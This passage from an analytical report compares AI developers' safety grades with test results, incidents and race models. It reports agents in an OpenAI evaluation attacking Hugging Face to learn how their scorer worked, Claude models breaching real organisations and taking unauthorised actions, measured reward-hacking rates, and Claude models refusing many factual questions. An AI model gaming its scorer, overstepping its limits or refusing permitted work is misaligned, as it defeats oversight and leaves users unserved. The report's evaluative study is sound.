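Only four of the nine companies described outside testing of their models before release. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned none, and the staff found no details for xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. OpenAI's programme was among the broadest. British and American government institutes tested GPT-5.5, as did private groups that specialise in biology, hacking and deception by AI systems. OpenAI gave outside testers up to three weeks of continuous access, and the fullest access it gave was to a version of the model without the training to refuse harmful requests. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic named only Britain's AI Security Institute as an outside tester, and one reviewer complained of its "minimal external footprint".

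OpenAI's outside tests finished only after its staff had been using the model widely, whereas Meta's finished before that stage. The timing matters because a model can do damage from inside the company, as the break-in at Hugging Face later showed. The testers' independence is also limited. OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay many of them, though both say payment never depends on the results. Both companies also make the final decision about what their own reports include. None of the nine developers had outsiders check the quality of its internal evaluations. An Illinois law will require annual audits of whether large developers follow their own frameworks, but only from 2028.

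Companies also differ in how they reward reports of faults. Anthropic has offered up to $35,000 for a new universal method of bypassing its safeguards, and OpenAI has offered $25,000 for one that works on biological questions. xAI pays for reports of conventional security faults but explicitly excludes reports about its models' behaviour.

Anthropic and OpenAI are the only two developers that publish a full whistleblower policy. Google DeepMind and Meta described theirs in the survey, and the other five have disclosed nothing comparable. Even the published policies are weak on how the company should investigate a report. The reviewers also found that practice did not always match policy. Meta, for instance, has a reasonable policy but has enforced an agreement that bars a former employee from disparaging the company. California now requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way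 to report catastrophic risks, so having one will reveal less about a company's intentions than it used to.

The developers differ most sharply in who can stop a release. Anthropic's framework includes a Responsible Scaling Officer and outside checks on whether the company has followed its procedures. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, but the leadership can override it. The reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a launch without the executives' agreement. Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment decisions, and xAI's does not specify who makes them. xAI became a benefit corporation in April 2023, with a stated purpose of helping society, but quietly gave up that status in May 2024.

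These differences nearly disappear in Existential Safety, where the best grade is a D+. A C requires only a basic strategy for keeping advanced AI under control, and the reviewers thought no company had one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored above the rest because they publish relevant research and support researchers elsewhere. OpenAI, for example, gave $7.5 million to a British government fund for work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend). One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". The frameworks also rarely state in numbers what would trigger stronger safeguards, and the four leading companies have all weakened earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the weakened pledges as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding.

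The grades match leaders' statements poorly. Musk sounds far more worried about AI than Zuckerberg does, yet Meta tests and discloses more than xAI and has a better framework. The grades match staff signatures on the pacing letter more closely. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rank in the same order on both measures, and Meta is ahead of xAI on both. But the letter came out after the reviewers had finished, so the signatures cannot count as a prediction of the grades, and three companies would fall into the same order by chance one time in six.

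Competitive position explains the broad pattern of grades about as well as attitude does. The three companies with the best grades have usually had the strongest models and can afford many testers, while DeepSeek, near the bottom, had no model in the top ten when the institute chose which companies to grade. xAI is again the exception, because it failed despite having a rich owner and capable models.

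### A rating of the frameworks alone

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates what companies promise in their safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies for SaferAI against 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the median was 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest at 8%. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would get 51%.

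Governance had the widest gap between the median score (20%) and the best available practice (75%). Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic's documented anything like an executive in charge of risk. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues think governance may be easier to improve than risk analysis, because companies can borrow practices from other industries. If so, low governance scores are stronger evidence of unwillingness than low risk analysis scores, since nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks.

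In its July 2025 round, SaferAI scored individual companies on a scale from 0% for a principle that a framework did not mention to 100% for exemplary measures, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Anthropic got 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The Index's grades for frameworks put the five in the same order, except that Google DeepMind is ahead of Meta (rank correlation 0.9). SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said that Google had done some good safety research but made few firm commitments, so its score may understate its practice.

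This agreement is weaker support than it appears, because the institute took its indicators for frameworks, and much of the underlying evidence, from SaferAI. Its own reviewers did only the scoring. The match suggests that two groups of judges read similar material in a similar way, so if the documents are misleading, both groups will be wrong.

### Objections to the Index

The most serious objection to the Index is that it rewards companies for disclosure. The institute concedes that it often cannot tell a company that discloses little from one that does little. Dropping Information Sharing and averaging the letter grades for the other five domains is a partial check. The first four and last three companies keep their places, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which were 0.01 apart, swap. Disclosure affects the other domains too, but outsiders can run benchmarks without a company's help. In Current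 Harms, which relies heavily on benchmarks, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both score higher than Meta. The ranking in the middle of the table therefore depends on what one chooses to measure, while Anthropic's first place depends less on that choice.

Another objection is that the institute is a campaigner. Its 37 indicators include whether a company has endorsed the institute's own Superintelligence Statement and whether it answered the institute's survey. The panel includes Sneha Revanur, who runs a group that lobbies for AI regulation, and David Krueger, who calls the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous". The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Max Tegmark, its president, said the purpose of the first edition was "not to shame anybody". In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming,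 2025), the institute welcomed the survey answers from five companies as a win for transparency, which suggests that it wants the grades to change behaviour as well as record it.

A panel of worried reviewers will probably grade every company harshly, which should lower all the scores without much affecting their order. A bigger problem for comparing attitudes with practices is that some indicators measure attitudes. One covers whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, and the reviewers criticised Mistral's leaders for playing them down. A company whose leaders sound worried will therefore score slightly better even if it does nothing else, so some of the correlation between attitude and grade comes from the scoring itself. Risk Assessment is better suited to testing whether attitudes predict practices, because the institute asked there for evidence of tests that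 companies had carried out.

The reviewers' freedom to choose weights is also a problem. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much the reviewers disagreed. The reviewers also seem to have applied some indicators unevenly. Several of the nine companies seek military work, and xAI has committed itself to providing AI to the military "without ideological constraints", but the reviewers explicitly weighed military use only against Anthropic, the top-ranked company.

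Mistral objects that the criteria do not suit open models. The objection has some merit, because one indicator concerns whether a company prevents users from training away its safeguards, which is very hard once anyone can download the weights. The evidence sheets count open weights as a form of deep access for outside researchers, but that did not raise Mistral's grade. But the objection does not explain most of Mistral's result. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai also publish weights and got a C− in Current Harms, where Mistral failed. A company with open models can also still publish a safety framework or a whistleblower policy.

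Chinese companies have a better case that they are treated unfairly, because they work under binding rules and have less reason to write voluntary policies. A Chinese provider may have to pass a security assessment before it launches a service, and penalties can reach 5% of turnover. The Future of Life Institute gave the reviewers for its *AI Safety Index* (2025) a guide to these rules, and the reviewers quoted in the index accepted that regulation gave Chinese firms a firmer baseline on some indicators. But the rules contain little about catastrophic risks, so they cannot make up for missing tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

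### Why a good grade does not mean a safe system

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns readers that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs. Most of the indicators record what a company has written, tested or set up, and the institute has to assume that official reports are true. A whistleblower policy makes nobody safer until an employee uses it and a manager acts on the report.

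Only Current Harms deals mainly with outcomes, and it makes up a sixth of the overall score. A company with an F in Current Harms and an A in each of the other five domains would average 3.33, a B+, which is far higher than the score of any company in the table.

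## Safety outcomes compared: model tests and incidents

Outsiders can check how a model behaves more directly than they can check a company's policies. They can give several developers' models the same requests and count the failures, or compare the incidents in which models did damage. In 2026, the developers with the best grades for safety practices mostly did best in the tests, but they also had the best-known incidents.

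### Safeguards against deliberate misuse

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, ranked four models by how well their safeguards stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive or cyber attacks. Safeguards include a model's training to refuse and its developer's filters and monitors. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model. FAR.AI counted an attack as a "universal jailbreak" if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and then estimated what an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find one.

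No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI could conclude only that finding a universal jailbreak would cost more than about $14,200. It found 249 universal jailbreaks for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the first at a cost of about $278, and 448 for xAI's Grok 4.5, the first at about $58. In the cyber domain alone, the cost for Grok was $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The 500 expert-guided attacks produced about six times as many failures in Grok as the 1,000 random ones, and about thirteen times as many in Gemini.

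This result fits the AI Safety Index, which gives Anthropic and OpenAI the best grades of the four, followed by Google DeepMind and then xAI. If the grades were unrelated to safeguards, there would still be a one in six chance that the two best-graded developers were the two whose safeguards held. The other two also finished in the order of their grades, which lowers the chance of the whole pattern to one in twelve. That is suggestive, but a comparison of four developers cannot provide much stronger evidence.

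Safeguards that earn a perfect score can still fail. If the 1,500 attacks were a random sample of those people might try, the absence of any successes would show, with 95% confidence, only that the true success rate is below about 0.2% (3 divided by 1,500). FAR.AI also deliberately left some known attacks out of the test. And Fable 5's safeguards had failed only weeks before. Anthropic released the model on 9 June, the American government restricted access to it three days later because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July once there was a fix, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. By the time FAR.AI published its results, the government order had given Anthropic a reason to strengthen the safeguards in addition to its own intentions.

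FAR.AI says every weakness it found belongs to a known class and has a known defence that other developers already use. If so, Google's poor result cannot come from a lack of money or knowledge, and safeguards are better evidence of a company's priorities than most outcomes are. The test results do not match what leaders say, though. Musk and Legg have both warned about AI for more than a decade, and the two models that failed came from their companies, xAI and Google. The share of staff who signed the pacing letter matches the results better. Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead of Google on both measures, while xAI came last on the leaderboard and was absent from the letter. But the letter appeared one day before the leaderboard, so neither could predict the other.

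Competitive position could explain these results just as well. In the August edition of the security company F5's model ranking, Fable 5 entered at the top for both security and capability, while Grok 4.5 entered at the bottom (F5's *capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026)). A developer with the most capable model has more to fear from misuse and usually has more money to prevent it. Rankings can also change quickly. F5's later *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* puts Grok 4.7 third with a score of 93.31, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 92.30. F5 sells security products and tests only common attacks, and a one-point difference means little. Still, xAI moved from the bottom to near the top without any visible change in Musk's views about AI.

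### How much depends on the test

Cisco, which sells networking and security equipment, tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI with about 30,000 harmful requests sent as single messages and nearly 7,000 other attempts made in conversations that continued after a refusal. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the models ranked differently in the two tests. Anthropic's models complied with a few per cent of single messages but with between 11% and 16% of the longer attempts. The rate rose from a few per cent to nearly 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and from about 18% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate in the longer test, about 8%, although it had done rather badly on single messages.

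Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest rate, 88%, with its reasoning mode off. With reasoning on, its rate fell by more than 40 points, which would put xAI ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A tester who picks one setting for each model may therefore unknowingly decide how the developers rank.

Comparisons that cover more developers are older. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) lists results from a Stanford benchmark of risks ranging from cyberattacks to rights violations. OpenAI's model scored 0.93 out of 1, followed by models from Anthropic (0.90), Alibaba Cloud (0.79), Google DeepMind (0.74), Meta (0.71), Z.ai (0.55), DeepSeek (0.48) and xAI (0.40). The rank correlation between these scores and the winter 2025 grades is 0.45. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least that high about 13% of the time.

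Two companies account for most of the mismatch. Alibaba Cloud had the lowest grade of the eight but the third-best score, while xAI had the fourth-best grade and the lowest score. Without them the correlation is 0.89, but dropping the cases that fit worst tends to raise any correlation. A stronger reason to discount the mismatch is that the bottom five grades were within 0.19 points of one another, so their order was close to arbitrary. The correlation with the July 2026 grades is 0.81, but those grades came after the benchmark results and so cannot have predicted them. The Index's reviewers also see the benchmark as one of their indicators, which should raise the correlation for both sets of grades.

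An overall safety score can make a model look fairly safe even when it does poorly on an important test. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), the overall scores of six developers' models ranged from 0.84 for xAI to 0.98 for OpenAI. Nearly all of that gap comes from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests on which xAI's model scored 0.40, DeepSeek's 0.47 and OpenAI's 0.98. Every model scored at least 0.92 on each of the other four tests.

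A model can also get a perfect score on such tests by refusing everything. The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026, is meant to prevent this. It combines five evaluations and tests each model on both harmful requests and harmless ones on the same subjects (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). The score averages the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless ones answered, with more weight on refusals.

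Suppose, with invented numbers, that a score counts refusals of harmful requests twice as much as answers to harmless ones. A cautious model that refuses 98% of harmful requests but answers only 70% of harmless ones would score (2 × 98 + 70) / 3, or about 89. A model that refuses 92% and answers 95% would score 93, even though it lets through four times as many harmful requests. This weighting may be right for a company buying a model for its staff, but it is less useful to someone who worries mainly about catastrophe, because a single answer about a weapon could outweigh many needless refusals.

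Artificial Analysis limited this first version to harms that almost everyone condemns, such as child abuse, self-harm, offensive hacking and weapons of mass destruction. It left out bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement. It tests closed models through the developer's own service but runs open-weight models itself, without separate safety filters. This imitates what a determined person could do with each model. As a result, a developer's score depends partly on whether it publishes its weights, which is as much a decision about openness as about safety.

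It is much less clear which of Anthropic and OpenAI is ahead than that both lead the others. In the summer of 2025 the two companies tested each other's models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated readily with simulated misuse, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. OpenAI found that Claude models were more prone than its own to some jailbreaks, and that they refused up to 70% of questions in tests of factual accuracy to avoid saying something false. Both companies had an interest in the results, but each published some that were unfavourable to it. Preliminary scores in EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* (2026) also put models from these two developers at the top, though the gaps are small. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has 81 points, GPT-5.5 has 76, and two models from Google and one from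 DeepSeek have 73 each.

### How agents behave in tests

The tests above mostly measure what a model will say when someone asks for something harmful. *Agents*, models that take a series of actions with little supervision, can also cause harm without being asked. The Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched in December 2026, includes a test of *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring to get a good result without doing the task.

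OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates, including 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) emphasises that open models did worst on the tracker, but in this test Grok and Gemini, both closed, did worse than the open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot.

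| Developer (Index grade) | Cost of finding a universal jailbreak (FAR.AI) | Success of longer attacks (Cisco) | Reward hacking (Gray Swan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (C+) | over $14,200 | 11–16% | 4.1% |
| OpenAI (C) | over $14,200 | nearly 25% | 0.8% |
| Google DeepMind (C) | $278 | 73% | 62.8% |
| xAI (F) | $58 | 88% | 50.9% |

The three tests used different models, and Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to Google's lighter and cheaper line, which puts Google at a disadvantage. Anthropic and OpenAI still take the top two places in each test. The one-in-six chance of this happening at random can't be multiplied across the three tests to get one in 216, because the results aren't independent. If two developers simply make safer models, they will do well in every test, and more tests will confirm that without explaining why. The evidence linking grades to outcomes still comes from only four companies.

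Gray Swan paid for the public tests itself, publishes the underlying results and says it kept full editorial control. It also does private work for AI laboratories, and one of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. A test in which OpenAI comes first therefore deserves some extra scrutiny. Nvidia helped develop 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks, but an Nvidia model came last in another of the tracker's tests, which is some reassurance that partners do not get favourable treatment.

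The other test covers *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads while working. Google, which had the worst result mentioned for reward hacking, did best on this test. Attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude models were close behind, while attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded 94.3% of the time. The rate for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.7%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

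Prompt injection results from July fit the grades no better. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports that 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5, compared with 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. For two smaller versions of GPT-5.6, the figures were 30.4% and 43.9%. Muse Spark was slightly more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol, although Meta's grade is much lower than OpenAI's.

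Prompt injection may track attitudes so poorly partly because customers care about it. A company that lets an agent read its email will not buy one that follows strangers' instructions, so even a developer with no interest in catastrophic risk has a commercial reason to fix the problem. The same applies to reward hacking, since nobody wants to pay for work that an agent only pretended to do. Safeguards against weapons and cyberattacks bring in less money and sometimes annoy legitimate users, such as biologists whose questions the model refuses. A developer that invests in them anyway accepts those drawbacks, so FAR.AI's results are better evidence about intentions than Gray Swan's.

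### When agents reached outside systems

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

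This looks like reward hacking on a very large scale by OpenAI's models. Five months later, OpenAI had the best result in Gray Swan's test of reward hacking. The company may have improved its training in the meantime. It is also possible that the 25 artificial scenarios don't capture what hundreds of agents will do together, or that newer models behave better because they recognise a test. The incident therefore makes the 0.8% rate less reassuring.

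On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that someone had misconfigured the tests and that a malicious software package from Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September. OpenAI's agents reached the Australian Medicare portal, and agents from Google and Meta have also reached outside systems.

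It is hard to say which company did worst. Anthropic's models breached more organisations than OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face incident, but that incident involved hundreds of agents working together after their isolation had failed. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic disclosed its incidents itself two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, and may have checked its old evaluations because of OpenAI's incident. Some of Anthropic's incidents were by then more than three months old, so the company had either missed them or kept quiet about them.

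The four developers in these incidents have the four highest grades in the Index. Other explanations for this overlap are more plausible than good practices making models more dangerous, so incident counts are not a reliable measure of safety.

### Why incident counts mislead

The number of known incidents depends on more than how dangerous a developer's models are. Write *E* for exposure, meaning how many times its agents run with a chance to do harm, *h* for the probability of an incident in each run, and *q* for the share of incidents that the developer or someone else finds and makes public. The expected number of known incidents *N* is then

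*N* = *E* × *h* × *q*

Suppose two developers each run a million agents. The careful one has 4 incidents and publishes 3 of them. The careless one has 20, but it hardly looks for them and only 1 becomes public. A newspaper would report three incidents at the careful company and one at the careless one, although the careless company's agents have incidents five times as often. Outsiders usually can't correct for this because they know neither how many agents each company runs (*E*) nor what share of its incidents becomes public (*q*).

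Companies that test seriously are highly exposed to incidents. The incidents at Hugging Face and at the three organisations all happened during evaluations, and a developer that never tests whether its agents can hack will not have an accident during such a test. This does little to excuse the companies concerned, because testing a dangerous model without reliable isolation is unsafe. But the same incident can be evidence both that a company took testing seriously and that it was careless in how it tested.

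Capability has a similar effect through *h*. Mistral and DeepSeek have failing grades, but their agents may be too weak to break into a well-defended system. If they catch up without improving their practices, their safety records could worsen quickly.

The incidents may also not be independent. Developers may hire the same contractors to build or run their evaluations, and if one contractor leaves a test environment connected to the internet, that mistake can cause incidents at several developers. Counting these incidents separately would exaggerate how widespread the problem is and make the developers look more alike than they are. Each company would still be responsible for choosing the contractor and checking its work.

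An experiment avoids most of these problems because the tester controls the exposure and sees every action. Britain's AI Security Institute ran agents 122 times and recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing their rates requires the number of runs for each model. Unless Mythos had at least 8.5 times as many runs as Sol, it took unauthorised actions at a higher rate, which would mean that the developer with the best grade for practice had the worse model in this experiment.

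Mythos 5 is essentially Fable 5 without the safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to organisations it trusts. So closely related models did very well when FAR.AI tested whether outsiders could misuse them and badly when the institute tested what they did unprompted. These results are compatible because a filter that stops a user from getting help with a weapon does not stop an agent from exceeding its instructions while doing legitimate work. A company can put great effort into preventing misuse and still not know how to train a model that stays within its limits. Good intentions help much less with this second problem because there are fewer methods for acting on them.

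Nobody has shown that good scores lead to fewer incidents. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the security of AI systems, lists this among the questions that need empirical study, along with whether different assessors reach the same result. A study comparing scores with incidents would need all developers to report incidents under the same rules, because otherwise those that don't report theirs would look safer.

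### Harm from products in use

Ordinary products can cause harm without a skilled attacker or a powerful agent. In January 2026 it emerged that Grok had been producing sexualised images on a large scale. Social Media Today's *Assessing the Safety of AI Projects [Infographic]* describes "illicit content en masse, sometimes of minors". The harm resulted from decisions about what an image generator should do for users, and other companies had been refusing requests for such images for years.

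xAI's current grades, an F both overall and for Current Harms, fit this case, but they were given after it. The Future of Life Institute added an indicator for major incidents to its summer 2026 edition, so reviewers could take the images into account. In the previous edition, published weeks before the scandal, xAI ranked fourth of eight companies, slightly ahead of Meta, so readers could not have told from the grades that it was the company most likely to cause this harm. Its low score on the Stanford benchmark in November 2025 was a better warning.

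Musk's statements about AI gave no warning, and there was little reason to expect one, because a person's attitude towards one kind of risk is weak evidence of how they will treat another. He has worried publicly about machines that escape human control, but someone can worry about that and still regard limits on what users may generate as censorship.

OpenAI and Google face a growing number of lawsuits from families who allege that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' thoughts of self-harm before those users killed themselves. The number of lawsuits again depends on how many people use each company's chatbot. If one company has 800 million users and eight lawsuits, and another has 20 million users and one lawsuit, the smaller company has five times as many lawsuits per user. A fair comparison would also have to consider how many users are young or unwell, and how long users talk to the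 chatbot.

Reports have linked Anthropic's system to a much deadlier event, a strike on a school in Minab during the American campaign against Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. The Index's reviewers criticised the company over these reports. Asked about the system's possible role in such a strike, Amodei said that he did not know how the military had used it, and that the use did not violate the company's "red lines" because a human had made the final decision. Anthropic had earlier given up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its models, because it feared autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Giving up the contract was a credible sign of what the company wanted to prevent, but it gave Amodei no way to find out what the military did with the model within the limits he had accepted.

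## Race models: how a lead and hostility to rivals change safety effort

The developers with the best safety grades also tend to have the strongest models, so we can't tell from their records whether good intentions or a comfortable lead made them safer. A *race model* is a mathematical model in which developers competing to be first choose between speed and safety. A theorist can use one to vary either the developers' intentions or the size of the lead while holding the other fixed. The results follow from the theorist's assumptions, so the models are most useful for working out how a lead or a hostile rival would affect safety if companies really faced that choice.

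### A lead, and a rival who might overtake

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, its speed without any precautions, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome, because the other teams never finish.

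A safe success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds safely, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 values a rival's safe success as much as its own, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. Its AI would then succeed with that probability, so overtaking is worth almost *s* − *D*. If the follower concedes instead, the leader's AI succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower. Conceding is at least as good as long as

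*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*, which means *s* ≤ *D*/*e*

The leader wants to win with as much safety as possible, so it chooses *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is greater than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower would overtake, because overtaking would give it a payoff of 0.3 and conceding only 0.25. At 0.4, both options give the follower 0.2. Either halving the enmity to 0.25 or doubling the lead to 0.4 raises the leader's safety level to 0.8 and lowers the risk to 20%.

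Armstrong and colleagues state this result briefly and do not mention that the race could also settle elsewhere. They are looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. If the leader wins ties and *D* is smaller than *e*, the leader's safety in equilibrium can be anywhere from *D* to *D*/*e*, provided the follower sets its own safety exactly *D* lower. The leader then loses the race if it adds any precautions, and the follower has no reason to overtake. In the example, the leader's safety could be as low as 0.2, with a risk of 80%.

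There are still good reasons to choose *D*/*e*. In the more dangerous equilibria, the follower is willing to win at a safety level so low that it would be better off conceding, which is a poor strategy if there is any chance that the leader makes a mistake. Both teams also prefer *D*/*e* to anything lower. Finally, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to the model in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* and found only one equilibrium. As the role of luck shrinks to zero, the leader's safety in that equilibrium approaches *D*/*e* and the follower's approaches 1 − *e* times that level.

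### Whose attitude matters

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity. If the two teams' enmities differ, the *e* in *D*/*e* should be the follower's, because the follower chooses between overtaking and conceding. The leader's goodwill alone therefore does not raise the limit on its safety. If the follower's enmity is 0.5, even a leader with no enmity stops at a safety of 0.4, because any more would lead the follower to overtake with a safety of only 0.2.

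Enmity also depends on how bad a team thinks a disaster would be. If a team values its own success at *W*, a rival's at *R* and a disaster at *X*, its enmity is (*W* − *R*) / (*W* − *X*). A follower that values these outcomes at 10, 5 and 0 has an enmity of 0.5. If it comes to value disaster at −10, its enmity falls to 0.25, and the leader's safety doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. In this model, the leader's safety therefore depends heavily on the follower's attitude to disaster rather than its own. An observer who compared each leader's statements with its own safety record would find hardly any relation between them.

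The exception is when the leader can bind itself to complete safety before the follower chooses. The follower would then overtake with a safety of just under 0.8, and the risk would fall from 60% to about 20%. A leader with an enmity below 0.5 would prefer this to winning with a safety of 0.4. But it would have to be willing to lose the race, and the follower would have to believe that the leader would not speed up again.

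Developers could also lower enmity by agreeing to share the prize. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack study a contract under which the winner donates part of any enormous profits to good causes. Developers then mind a rival's win less, because the rival keeps less of the prize. If developers pledge a share *t* of the prize, and *d* measures how much they dislike the money going to those causes (on the same scale as enmity), their enmity *e* falls to *e*(1 − *t*) / (1 − *td*). If *d* is 0.2, pledging half the prize would lower an enmity of 0.5 to about 0.28. In the earlier example, the leader's safety would rise to 0.72 and the risk would fall to 28%.

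Bova and colleagues find that developers gain most from such a contract when the race is most dangerous. Their version of the contract takes effect only if every developer signs, which prevents some from leaving the donations to others. The winner might still become powerful enough to ignore the contract, which is a harder problem. The contract also doesn't weaken a developer's non-financial reasons for wanting to win, such as keeping a rival country from controlling the technology.

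### More teams and more information

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues treat each team's capability as a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, teams differ mainly in capability and gain relatively little by skimping on precautions. The researchers then compare three situations: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and all capabilities are public.

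In the first case, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *x* raises its chance of winning by *x*/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, where *n* is the number of teams, and if it would have won anyway, the cut only adds *x* to the risk of disaster. It stops cutting when *se*/μ equals 1/*n*, so its safety is μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Below that maximum, doubling the number of teams halves their safety, because each team is less likely to win and only the winner's precautions matter.

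The table gives the chance of disaster for some examples, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Enmity *e* | Maximum capability μ | Teams | No capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
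| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. When capabilities are public, this happens because the average gap between the best two teams, μ/(*n* + 1), shrinks as more teams join. In the last two rows, however, five teams that know only their own capabilities are slightly safer than two such teams, because only weak teams cut corners there and a weak team rarely comes first out of five.

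Information can also make the race more dangerous. Teams that know nothing about capabilities are always at least as safe as better-informed ones, which the paper calls "the curse of too much information". Whether public or private knowledge is worse depends on the model's parameters. A near tie is dangerous when capabilities are public, however capable the two teams are. When capabilities are private, the danger comes from low-capability winners, who become very rare as μ grows.

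In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers were close to the safest case, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Today developers publish benchmark results and outsiders rank new models within days. This puts released models much closer to the public case, though a company can still hide what it has not released.

The role of μ also limits what competition can excuse, because developers in this model adopt any precaution that barely slows them down. If the known defences that Google and xAI lacked in FAR.AI's tests would barely hurt their ability to compete, pressure to be first does not explain why the two companies went without them. If the defences annoy enough legitimate users to lose business, the model could still apply.

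### Adding luck

The highest score always wins in the original model, which is hard to believe of research. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who write about states racing for military technology, let the team with the lower score win sometimes. If two teams have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

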